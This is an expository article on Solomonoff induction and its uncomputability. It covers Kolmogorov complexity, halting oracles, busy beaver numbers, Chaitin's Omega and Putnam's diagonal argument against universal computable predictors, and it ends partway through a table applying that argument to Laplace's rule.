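# Solomonoff induction and the halting problem: uncomputable complexity measures in idealised inference

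## Programs, description length and universal prediction

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next item in a sequence from the items seen so far. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. The method combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data, giving shorter programs more weight. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it. If some program describes the source of the data, the method's predictions converge on the right probabilities.

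No computer can carry out the method. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can tell which ones they are, so no procedure can finish the sum that the method requires. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's framework solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) name uncomputability as its main drawback in *Algorithmic probability*. Solomonoff (2009) came to regard it as "a desirable feature", arguing in *Algorithmic Probability* that every method a computer can carry out must miss some regularity that a computer could generate. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) starts from the same fact but concludes in *Solomonoff Induction* that there can be no universal prediction method.

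Whether the ideal predictor's uncomputability is a defect or an unavoidable consequence of its generality depends on what computers cannot do, on an exact measure of description length, and on what the predictor provably achieves.

### Machines and the halting problem

The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. The Church–Turing thesis holds that some Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following explicit rules. Because each table is finite, one can code it as a whole number and list all the machines in order. A universal machine takes the number of any machine and an input, and simulates that machine on the input. An ordinary computer would be universal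 if it had unlimited memory. A program is an input to a universal machine.

The definition does not require a program to stop. Solomonoff gives the example of a loop that starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats while the result is above 4. When he wrote, people had tried every starting number up to more than sixty million and the loop had always ended, but nobody knew whether it ends for every number.

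The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program, whether it eventually stops. No program can do this. Suppose there were a program H that, given the text of any program p and an input x, printed "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs forever. We could then build another program, D, that takes the text of p and runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H prints "yes", D enters an endless loop; if H prints "no", D stops. Suppose D is given its own text. If D stops, H printed "no" and was wrong. If D runs forever, H printed "yes" and was wrong. So H cannot exist. The result also covers programs that take no input, since one can always write the input into the program.

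If a program stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop.

### Oracles and levels of computability

A halting oracle is an imagined device that correctly determines whether any given ordinary program halts. Mathematicians use it to compare how difficult problems are by asking what a machine could compute if it could consult the oracle at any point and use the answers.

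A machine with a halting oracle would have a halting problem of its own. Programs that consult the oracle can also run forever, and the argument with D applies to them unchanged. Given an oracle program H that decided halting for all oracle programs, one could build an oracle program D that does the opposite of whatever H predicts. A more powerful oracle could decide halting for these programs, but the programs that consult it would have their own unsolvable halting problem, and so on without end. Logicians call the resulting series of levels the arithmetical hierarchy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a machine at each level as one that may query a halting oracle for the level below.

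The level of a question depends on how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in its definition. "Program p stops" means that there is a number of steps after which p has stopped. "Program p stops on every input" means that for every input there is such a number, and the added "for every" makes the question undecidable even for a machine with a halting oracle.

Probabilities are real numbers, for which the levels correspond to different kinds of approximation. A real-valued function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any requested accuracy. For example, a program can compute the probability that n tosses of a fair coin produce a particular string of n bits, which is 2^−n.

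A function is lower semicomputable if a program can print lower bounds that rise towards the true value, with no way to know how close each bound is. An example is the function that equals 1 for programs that stop and 0 for programs that do not. To approximate its value for a given program, the approximating program prints 0, runs the given program, and prints 1 if it ever stops. The bounds are always valid and end at the right value, but someone looking at a 0 cannot tell whether it is final.

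A program can approximate a limit computable function by printing guesses that settle on the right value at some unknown time, but the guesses may rise and fall before then. One example is the function that takes two programs, p and q, and subtracts the halting value of q (1 if it halts, 0 if it doesn't) from that of p. The guess starts at 0, goes up by one if p halts and goes down by one if q halts. It changes at most twice, yet no program can compute rising lower bounds or falling upper bounds that converge to the function's value. Leike and Hutter compare the approximating program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer.

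Limit computable functions are exactly those that a machine with a halting oracle can compute. To find a value to within 2^−n, the machine asks the oracle whether a search for a later guess that differs from the current one by more than 2^−n would ever halt. If so, the machine moves to the next guess and asks again. Since the guesses converge, the answer is eventually no, and the current guess is then close enough. Conversely, an ordinary program can imitate the oracle by assuming that every program still running will run forever, and starting again whenever one of them halts. Each computation asks the oracle only finitely many questions, so the imitation is eventually correct. Leike and Hutter treat limit computability as a minimum requirement for an ideal model of learning, because an ordinary machine cannot even approximate a function that lacks it.

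### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description shorter than the record itself.

The definition requires programs to be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can detect where a program ends from the program alone, so no program is the beginning of another. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), a translation of the dissertation Leonid Levin wrote under Andrey Kolmogorov in 1971, gives a simple way to make any string self-delimiting, which is to write every bit twice and finish with 01. The string 101 becomes 11001101, and a machine that reads the bits in pairs stops at the first pair whose bits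 differ. Shorter self-delimiting codes exist. Levin proves that requiring 2^−length to sum to at most 1, the condition that self-delimiting codes satisfy, adds no more than about 2 log2 k bits to a shortest description of k bits, or about 20 bits when k is 1,000.

The lengths of self-delimiting programs can be converted into probabilities. If we choose bits by tossing a fair coin, the chance of spelling out a given n-bit program is 2^−n. Two different self-delimiting programs cannot both begin the same sequence of tosses, so the probabilities of all the programs sum to at most 1.

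The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine. Most strings are incompressible. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. No program can compute K, which is closely related to the halting problem.

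K depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length of a program that makes U simulate V. Putting this program in front of the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x. So for every x, the complexity of x on U is at most its complexity on V plus c. This result, the invariance theorem, makes K a property of strings rather than of programming languages, if the strings are long enough for c to be negligible.

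The theorem does not limit how much the complexity of a given string can depend on the choice of universal machine. For any string x, we can define a machine that prints x when its program begins with 0, and otherwise discards the first bit and runs the rest as a program for U. This machine is universal, and x has complexity 1 on it. Sterkenburg makes the general point that the complexities per symbol given by two fixed machines converge as a sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, we can choose two machines that disagree about its complexity by any amount.

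Several people reached the idea independently. Solomonoff, who published first, in 1964, wanted a starting point for prediction. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he concedes that the paper contained few rigorous results. Kolmogorov, who published in 1965, wanted a definition of randomness that would apply to finite strings (Sterkenburg 2018, *Universal Prediction*). Gregory Chaitin followed in 1969. Levin then supplied the mathematical framework in which researchers now state Solomonoff's method.

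### Prediction by weighted mixture

A predictor reads a growing string of bits and gives a probability for each possible next bit. The product of the probabilities it gave to the bits that came is the probability it gave to the whole string. Such an assignment μ is a probability measure if the empty string has probability 1 and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every string x, where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 and by a 1.

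A predictor's log loss is the sum, over the bits seen so far, of −log2 of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. The loss on a single bit is one bit if the predictor gave the true value a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave it 1/4, and zero if it gave it 1. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss on a string x is −log2 μ(x). Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, can store x in about that many bits and recover it without error, so a good predictor is also a good compressor.

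Now take a list of predictors ν1, ν2, ν3 and so on, and give each a positive weight so that the weights w1, w2, w3 … add up to at most 1. Their mixture ξ gives the string x the probability

ξ(x) = w1·ν1(x) + w2·ν2(x) + w3·ν3(x) + …

To predict the next bit, the mixture first multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the data so far, then rescales the weights. This update is Bayes' rule, with the original weights as the prior. The mixture then averages the predictors' probabilities for the next bit using the updated weights.

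No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and ξ(x) ≥ wi·νi(x) for each i. Taking minus log2 of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 νi(x) + log2(1/wi)

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most log2(1/wi) bits. The derivation doesn't assume that any predictor on the list is correct, and it makes no assumption about where x came from. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that an adversary may choose the data.

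### The universal semimeasure

The obvious choice for the list is the class of all computable probability measures, and one of Solomonoff's 1964 models was a mixture of these. But no program can list exactly those measures, because a program meant to define one may never halt on some string. No procedure can filter out exactly the programs that fail in this way.

Sterkenburg explains that Turing's theory already contained a way round the obstacle. There is no computable list of all the programs that give an answer on every input, but there is a computable list of all programs, including those that never answer on some inputs. Levin's framework applies the same idea to probability. It uses monotone machines, which read their input and write their output one bit at a time and never erase what they have written. Suppose the input is a sequence of fair coin tosses, and let ν(x) be the probability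 that the output begins with x. The machine may print x and then compute forever without printing anything more, so ν(x0) + ν(x1) can be smaller than ν(x).

A semimeasure assigns probabilities to strings but allows some probability to be lost. The empty string has probability at most 1, and the probabilities of a string's one-symbol extensions sum to at most the probability of the string itself. How to interpret the lost probability is disputed. The semimeasures that monotone machines generate from coin tosses are exactly the lower semicomputable ones, and a program can list them all because it can list all the machines.

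Apply this construction to a universal monotone machine U, and the result is the universal semimeasure M, the prior of Solomonoff induction. M(x) is the probability that U, reading random bits, outputs a string beginning with x. As a sum, it is

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

where |p| is the length of p and the sum runs over the programs p that make U print x, possibly with more output after it. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, adds a condition against double counting: a program counts only if it no longer yields x once its last bit is gone. If 011 and 10110 were the only programs to qualify for some x, M(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32, or 5/32. A program can approach the true value from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−|p| whenever one of them has finished printing x.

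M is also a mixture, or weighted sum, of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A universal machine can read a self-delimiting code for a number i and then imitate the i-th monotone machine on the rest of the input. Random tosses begin with a given ℓ-bit code with probability 2^−ℓ, so each semimeasure has weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its code. M therefore has the property of dominance, meaning that for every predictor ν in the class there is a positive constant c such that M(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every x. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states as a theorem that such a semimeasure exists. M is itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it dominates, whereas no mixture of all the computable measures is itself a computable measure.

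Levin saw early that dominance has uses beyond prediction. In letters to Kolmogorov, which *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) reprints, he credits the universal semimeasure to an article he wrote with Alexander Zvonkin and uses it to test statistical hypotheses. The test rejects the hypothesis that the data x come from a measure P if M(x) is more than 2^m times P(x). If the hypothesis is true, the test rejects it with probability at most 2^−m.

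Because short codes carry large weights, many authors read M as a formal version of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations should be preferred. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity plays any role here. One can define the same family of universal semimeasures with input bits that are not fair coin tosses. This removes the link between a program's length and its probability but preserves dominance, the only property that the guarantees below require.

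### What the universal predictor guarantees

Because M is a mixture, its log loss on every sequence is at most log2(1/w) bits more than that of a predictor with weight w. A predictor with a self-delimiting description of 100 bits has a weight of about 2^−100, so M's loss is at most about 100 bits more than that predictor's, plus a constant for translating the description into the format of U.

The bound on M's extra loss does not grow with the data. An extra loss of 100 bits averages 0.1 bits per symbol over a thousand symbols and 0.0001 over a million. If the 100-bit predictor predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, its own loss is zero, so M's total loss stays below about 100 bits forever. M's loss is at least one bit each time it gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so, ignoring the constant, this can happen at most 100 times in the whole infinite sequence.

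The bound, however, only compares M with other predictors. If every predictor with a short description does badly on some data, M may do badly too. Ebtekar and colleagues also grant that the constant becomes large when the rival is a specialised method full of background knowledge. They propose giving U an extra tape that holds all the information the observer already has, so that a short program can look up the knowledge such a method needs. (They call this tape an oracle, but it stores ordinary data, such as a snapshot of the internet, and does not settle halting questions.) Solomonoff similarly treats the choice of machine as the place where prior knowledge enters. Under both proposals, M is not neutral at the start, because the choice of machine determines which predictors have short programs.

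If a computable source generates the data, more follows. Let μ be a computable probability measure, and let the data be a random sequence from μ. At each step, take the probability that M gives to a 1, subtract the probability that μ gives to it, and square the difference. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which he published in 1978, puts a limit on the sum of these squares over all time:

expected total squared error ≤ about (K(μ) · ln 2) / 2

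Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Solomonoff states the theorem for a normalised version of M, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step to add up to 1. The proof again uses dominance. In natural logarithms, M's total expected extra loss against μ is at most ln(1/w), or about K(μ) · ln 2. The expected extra loss at each step is at least twice the squared difference between M's and μ's probabilities, so halving the total gives the bound.

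For a source with a 100-bit description, the limit on the total squared error is about 35. An error of more than 0.1 in one probability adds more than 0.01 to this total, so on average M makes fewer than about 3,500 errors of that size, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff concludes that the error shrinks faster than 1/n after n bits. That is slightly too strong as a claim about each step. Because the total is finite, the squared errors can't stay above a fixed multiple of 1/n, but rare large errors can still occur late in the sequence. Leike and Hutter cite a related result on the number of wrong guesses. If a forecaster who knows μ expects to make E wrong guesses, Solomonoff induction makes E plus a term of the order of √E.

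Of the two guarantees, only the convergence theorem requires a computable source. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The log-loss bound restricts only the predictors M is compared with, and guarantees that M does nearly as well as any predictor in its class, whatever the source. The log-loss bound is therefore the safer defence of M, because a limit on the methods people can use is far easier to accept than a limit on what the world can produce.

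Its weak point is that M's predictions are harder to compute than M itself. M is lower semicomputable, but a forecast requires the ratio M(x1)/M(x). As the approximations improve, the numerator and denominator both rise, so the ratio can move either way. The predictions are still limit computable, but Leike and Hutter proved that they are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg argues that a forecaster cannot wait forever and must at some point settle for the current approximation. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, and no computable predictor is universal. If no program can decide this, the method cannot be carried out mechanically.

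Solomonoff replies that practical prediction never requires knowing how far an approximation is from the ideal. Established techniques such as cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from it, can estimate how well an approximation will predict in future, and a longer search can always find better models. This is a sound defence of the approximations, since we can judge each one by its results. But M's guarantees do not carry over to them, because those guarantees come from including every program in the mixture, and an approximation that stops after a finite time has left out almost all of them.

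## Kolmogorov complexity and the halting problem

The shortest proof that no program can compute K adapts Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that no English phrase of under a hundred letters describes". That phrase itself has under a hundred letters, so it describes the number that supposedly has no such description. English is too vague for the paradox to prove anything, but *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) turns it into a theorem by using program length, which is exact.

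Suppose some program could compute K. We could then write a program B that goes through all strings in order of length, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds 1,000,000. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. B consists of the program for K, some instructions for the search, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits in binary and 42 in Levin's doubled code. If the first two parts take 10,000 bits, B is 10,042 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. The same contradiction arises however long the program for K is, because doubling the threshold adds only two bits to B, so some threshold always exceeds B's length.

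### Approximation from above

A program can still approximate K(x) from above. It runs all programs in parallel and, whenever one halts with output x, records that program's length if it is the shortest so far. Each recorded length is an upper bound on K(x), and the bounds eventually reach K(x). But a shorter program may still be running, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will halt.

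A program that prints only true lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity cannot print one far above its own length. Suppose L is such a program, about 10,000 bits long, and it prints a statement "K(x) > m" with m of at least 1,000,000. A second program, B, could run L until the first such statement appears and then print the string x in it. B would also be only about 10,000 bits long, so K(x) would be far below 1,000,000 and the statement would be false. More than 99.9% of million-bit strings have a complexity of at least 999,990, but L cannot certify this for any of them. The same limit applies to proofs from a fixed set of axioms, because a program can list everything that the axioms prove.

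A looser guarantee is also impossible. If a program could estimate K(x) without ever exceeding twice its true value, half the estimate would be a lower bound on K(x), which B could use.

### From a halting oracle to K and back

With a halting oracle, K becomes computable. To find K(x), one can go through the programs in order of length, using the oracle to skip those that never halt, and run each of the others to the end. The first program that prints x is a shortest one, and its length is K(x). The oracle is needed only to keep the search from getting stuck on a program that runs forever. *The Fertile Steppe* (2025), which sets out this procedure, notes that it queries the oracle more than once and that K does not reduce to halting in the stricter sense that allows a single query. A few queries are enough, though, because a program that searches for a description of x of at most m bits halts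 exactly when K(x) ≤ m, so one can find K(x) by binary search. For a string of 1,000 bits this takes about eleven queries.

The opposite direction is harder because K(x) is a single number that contains no explicit information about which programs halt. In *Program-Size Complexity Computes the Halting Problem* (1995), Chaitin, Arslanov and Calude gave two proofs that an oracle for K decides halting.

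Chaitin's proof uses the fact that if an n-bit program halts after t steps, then t can be computed by running the program and counting its steps. So K(t) ≤ n + c, where c is the length of the counting instructions. Now suppose that an n-bit program is still running at time T, and that every number from T upwards has a complexity greater than n + c. Then the program will never halt, because its halting time would have a complexity of at most n + c.

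We still need to find such a T using the oracle. For a given length m, we query the oracle for the complexity of every m-bit string, then run the approximation from above until its bounds for all these strings reach the oracle's values. Let β(m) be the number of steps this takes.

Every number k from β(m) upwards is complex. Given m and k, one can run the approximation for k steps, by which time all its bounds for m-bit strings are exact, and print the most complex m-bit string. That string has complexity m + K(m), up to a constant. Descriptions of m and k are enough to produce it, so K(m) + K(k) must be at least m + K(m), again up to a constant. Cancelling K(m) leaves K(k) > m − d for some constant d. If we set m = n + c + d, every number from β(m) upwards has a complexity greater than n + c, so β(m) is the T we needed. We can then decide whether an n-bit program halts by running it for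 β(n + c + d) steps, because a program that hasn't halted by then never will.

Arslanov and Calude's proof is more abstract. Given any program, an oracle for K lets one find a string too complex for that program to have printed, and so construct another program that lists a different set of strings. By an earlier theorem, any problem of the right kind that makes this construction possible is as hard as the halting problem. Deciding halting does not require all of K. *Kolmogorov complexity and the Recursion Theorem* (2009) proves that, for every universal machine, an oracle that supplies one string of maximal complexity for each length is enough.

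Chaitin's argument also shows that the time by which the bounds on K are final for all m-bit strings grows faster than any computable function of m. If some computable function were always at least as large as β, we could use it in place of β and decide halting without an oracle.

### Busy beaver numbers

Tibor Radó defined the best-known function of this kind in 1962. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with two symbols and n states (rows in its rule table) takes when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(n), or any larger number, could decide whether each of these n-state machines halts by running it for that many steps. BB therefore grows faster than every computable function. Chaitin and colleagues use a version that counts bits instead of states. Their Σ(n) is the largest number whose complexity is at most n. For some constant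 c, every n-bit program that halts does so in fewer than Σ(n + c) steps.

The first four busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870. In 1989, Marxen and Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after that many steps, but the proof that no halting five-state machine runs longer came only in 2024. *BB(5) = 47,176,870*, by the online collaboration bbchallenge, announced the proof. Members of the collaboration wrote it in Coq, a program that checks every step.

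Nobody knows the value of BB(6). Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that one contributor raised the lower bound twice within nine days in June 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the contributor, who goes by mxdys, found a machine that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps. Here 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below. The bound is evaluated from the right, starting with a tower of about eight tens. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second is the height of a third.

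Determining BB(6) requires settling whether each six-state machine halts. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent machines once, down from 1,326 at the end of 2025. Progress sped up in September, and BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), attributes much of this to AI solvers. Some of the remaining machines may stay undecided for a long time. Deciding whether one of them, Antihydra, halts means solving a relative of the Collatz problem, which is whether the halving-and-tripling loop ends for every starting number. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, but no one has proved it.

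If Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), whose axioms suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics, is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB for some larger numbers of states. One can build a Turing machine that goes through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of BB for this machine's number of states, since it could then prove that the machine never halts by verifying that it is still running after BB steps.

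Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a machine of this type with 7,910 states. By August 2025, the smallest known machine had 432. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, four improvements between 11 and 21 October 2026 brought the record down to 215, and three of them involved ChatGPT or Claude. Therefore, if ZF is sound, it cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any n ≥ 215. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF already cannot prove the value of BB(20).

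### The cost of deciding halting from random strings

Chaitin's method requires waiting β(m) steps, which is impractically slow. Complexity theorists have asked whether a faster method could decide halting in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They usually allow the method a weaker oracle, which only identifies whether a string is random, meaning that no program shorter than the string prints it. They often work with plain complexity, a variant of K that does not require programs to be self-delimiting.

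For plain complexity, the answer depends on the universal machine. Milovanov (2024), in *On the computational power of C-random strings*, constructed a machine for which a polynomial-time method exists. The main idea is easiest to see with an oracle that gives the complexity itself. Start with a universal machine E on which every string has an even complexity; such machines are easy to build. Define a new machine that reads the first bits of its input:

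- If the input begins with 00, the new machine runs the rest on E and prints the result.
- If the input begins with 1, it runs the rest on E to get a string x, then runs x as a program, and prints x only if that program halts.

The new machine is universal because the inputs beginning with 00 give every string a description at most two bits longer than its shortest one on E. If program x halts, its shortest description begins with 1 and has odd length. If x doesn't halt, all its descriptions begin with 00, and the shortest has even length. So x halts exactly when its complexity is odd, which can be checked with one query to the oracle. To use only the weaker oracle, Milovanov replaces x with a random fingerprint of x and arranges for the randomness of certain strings to indicate whether x halts.

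In *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, Milovanov (2026) proves the opposite for another machine. He constructs a universal machine for which no polynomial-time method can decide halting from the random strings, or even from an oracle that answers every question of the form "is the complexity of x at most k?". A fast method for halting would also give a fast way to count the strings of complexity at most m, because "are there at least k such strings?" is a halting question, and about m such questions are enough to find the exact number. Milovanov designs the machine so that every polynomial-time method gets this count wrong for some m. The machine reserves inputs that begin with 1 for additional short descriptions, which the construction assigns according to what each method would answer.

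Both machines satisfy the invariance theorem, so their complexities differ by at most a constant. That difference usually doesn't matter, but here it determines whether a fast method exists. A slower method works on every machine. Martin Kummer showed in 1996 that a program can turn any x into a list of strings, at least one of which is random exactly when x halts. Milovanov reports, however, that no single computable time limit holds for this method on all universal machines. Kolmogorov complexity and the halting problem are therefore equivalent on every universal machine, but the time needed to use the equivalence depends on the machine.

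### The halting sequence and Omega

The halting problem can be encoded as a sequence for M to predict. If all bit strings are listed by length, and alphabetically within each length, the halting sequence has a 1 in position i if the i-th string is a program that halts, and a 0 otherwise. Its first million bits cover all programs of up to 18 bits and most 19-bit programs.

These million bits contain very little information. If we know how many of the first n programs halt, we can run all n in parallel until that many have halted. The rest never will, so we can write down the whole table. The count is a number between 0 and n, which takes about log2 n bits, or 20 for n = 1,000,000. Janis Barzdins published the general bound in 1968. If n is given, log2 n bits plus a constant are enough to describe the first n bits of the table, and the same is true of any set whose members a program can list.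 Including n in the description at most roughly doubles its length. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) accordingly describes the halting sequence as highly redundant.

The hard part is finding the number of halting programs. The proportion of shorter programs that halt is not a reliable basis for estimating it, because Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) prove in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that this proportion does not converge on the optimal machines they study. The number must also be exact. If it is one too high, the procedure waits forever, and if it is one too low, the table contains a mistake.

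Berry's argument shows that no method can compress the halting table much further. Given the table for all programs of up to j bits, which has 2^(j+1) − 1 entries, we can run the programs that halt, collect their outputs, and print the first string that is not among them. That string has a complexity greater than j, so the table must have a complexity of at least j, less a constant. Since j is about log2 of the table's length, the count of halting programs is close to the shortest possible description of the table.

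Chaitin's Omega contains the same information without the redundancy. It is the probability that a universal self-delimiting machine halts when its input bits come from fair coin tosses:

Ω = Σ 2^−|p|

The sum runs over all programs p that halt. If 01, 100 and 1110 were the only ones, Ω would be 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 0.0111 in binary. A program can approximate Ω from below in the same way as M, adding 2^−|p| whenever a program p halts.

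The first n bits of Ω determine whether each program of up to n bits halts. If we run the approximation until the sum reaches the number given by those bits, the remaining distance to Ω is less than 2^−n. A program of at most n bits that halted later would add at least 2^−n and push the sum above Ω, which is impossible, so every such program that has not halted by then will run forever. The first 19 bits of Ω therefore determine 1,048,575 bits of the halting sequence, one for each program of up to 19 bits.

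It follows that Ω is incompressible. From its first n bits we can find all the halting programs of up to n bits, run them, and print a string of complexity greater than n. So, for some constant c, the first n bits of Ω have complexity greater than n − c for every n. In this respect they are like the results of n coin tosses, although Ω is exactly defined and involves no chance.

By the same reasoning, a program that decides halting correctly for all machines up to some size must itself be at least about that complex, as the essay *Complexity and Intelligence* explains. The essay also warns that a more complex program isn't necessarily more capable, since adding random bits raises a program's complexity without making it any better at mathematics. A million coin tosses are about as complex as the first million bits of Ω, but they don't help decide which programs halt.

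### How M predicts the two sequences

M predicts the halting sequence very well. A monotone machine that applies the counting trick to a guess shows why. It reads a self-delimiting code for a number j, then j more bits, which it treats as a guess at how many of the first 2^j programs halt. It runs those programs until that many have halted, then prints a table of which ones halted.

For n = 1,000,000 we can take j = 20, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Random tosses produce the right 20-bit count with probability 2^−20. The number 20 is 10100 in binary, so Levin's doubled code for it has 12 bits. The machine therefore prints the correct million bits with a probability of at least 2^−32. M dominates this machine's semimeasure, so

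−log2 M(first million bits) ≤ 32 + c

where c is the length of the code that describes the machine to U. In general, M's total log loss on the first n bits is at most log2 n plus a term of the order of log2 log2 n and a constant. Tossing a coin for each bit would cost 1,000,000 bits. Even if c were 1,000, M's loss would average about 0.001 bits per symbol.

M's loss cannot be much lower than log2 n either. The probabilities that M gives to all strings of length n sum to at most 1, so a self-delimiting code can describe any such string x in about −log2 M(x) + K(n) bits. If M's loss were far below log2 n, the halting table would have a shorter description than Berry's argument allows. (For a table that covers all programs of up to j bits, K(n) is only about K(j), which is of the order of log2 log2 n.)

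A semimeasure's ability to lose probability is essential here. If a guess at the count is too high, the machine waits forever and prints nothing, so that guess's share of the probability is lost. If a guess is too low, the machine prints a 0 for some program that halts, and the guess is ruled out once the data reach that program. The correct guess remains consistent with the data. A computable measure cannot leave guesses running forever in this way, and computable methods do far worse on the halting sequence.

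M predicts Ω no better than coin tossing does, up to a constant. Fair coin tossing is one of the predictors in the mixture, so M's loss on the first n bits is at most n plus a constant. To beat coin tossing by m bits, M would have to give some beginning of Ω at least 2^m times the probability that coin tossing gives it. Under coin tossing, the chance of ever meeting a string with this property is at most 2^−m, for the same reason that Levin's statistical test rarely rejects a true hypothesis. A program can list these strings, and because they are so rare, each can be described in about m bits fewer than its length, plus the few bits needed to state m. Any beginning of Ω on the list could therefore be compressed by nearly m bits, but no beginning of Ω can be compressed by more than a constant. So M's loss on the first n bits of Ω is n bits, give or take a constant that doesn't depend on n.

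Despite this difference, M's probability for longer and longer beginnings falls to zero on both sequences, roughly as 1/n on the halting sequence and as 2^−n on Ω. If a k-bit program prints an infinite sequence, M's probability for its beginnings never drops below 2^−k. Only sequences that some program prints have a positive lower bound like this, and no program prints either of these two. M's total loss on the halting sequence therefore grows without limit, but only by about one bit each time the length of the data doubles. M gives the halting sequence as a whole zero probability, however well it predicts the next bit.

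This success offers no practical way to find out which programs halt. M's forecasts are limit computable but not computable, and an approximation's forecast for a program can change at any time, for instance when the program halts after a trillion steps. With a halting oracle one could calculate the forecasts to any accuracy, but it would also give the next bit of the halting sequence directly.

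## Why no computable predictor is universal

M does well on every pattern that a computer can generate, but no computer can calculate its forecasts. No other design can keep M's guarantees and also run on a computer, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his method.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which aimed to define by formal rules how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took Carnap to be looking for an "optimum" or "universal" learning machine. Putnam argued that such a machine should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it as a method. He then proved that no machine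 meets both requirements.

The demand to detect every computable pattern can mean that the machine's forecasts must converge to the right ones whenever a computable source generates the data, or that the machine must do about as well as any computable method, whatever the data. Sterkenburg compares the second aim to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which concedes that induction may fail but holds that it will succeed if any method does.

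Putnam's proof was somewhat involved, but Sterkenburg gives a short version that works for both readings. Given any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. If p gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, the next bit is 0; otherwise, it is 1. A program can print this sequence because p is computable. But p never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per symbol. A rival predictor that runs the same construction predicts every bit with certainty and has zero loss. So p fails to learn a computable pattern, and the gap between its total loss and that of a computable rival grows without limit. This is a diagonal construction, like the program D in the proof about the halting problem, which does the opposite of whatever H predicts.

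A program can calculate p's probabilities only to finite accuracy, so it may never determine whether a probability very close to 1/2 is above or below it. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, close this technical gap in the argument by allowing p's probability for the n-th bit to be as high as 1/2 · (1 + 1/n²). The product of all the factors 1 + 1/n² is about 3.7, so p's probability for the first n bits is at most 4 · 2^−n, and its loss is at least n − 2 bits.

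The construction is easy to apply to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 by adding one to the number of 1s so far and dividing by the number of bits so far plus two.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written | Probability of that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
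| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

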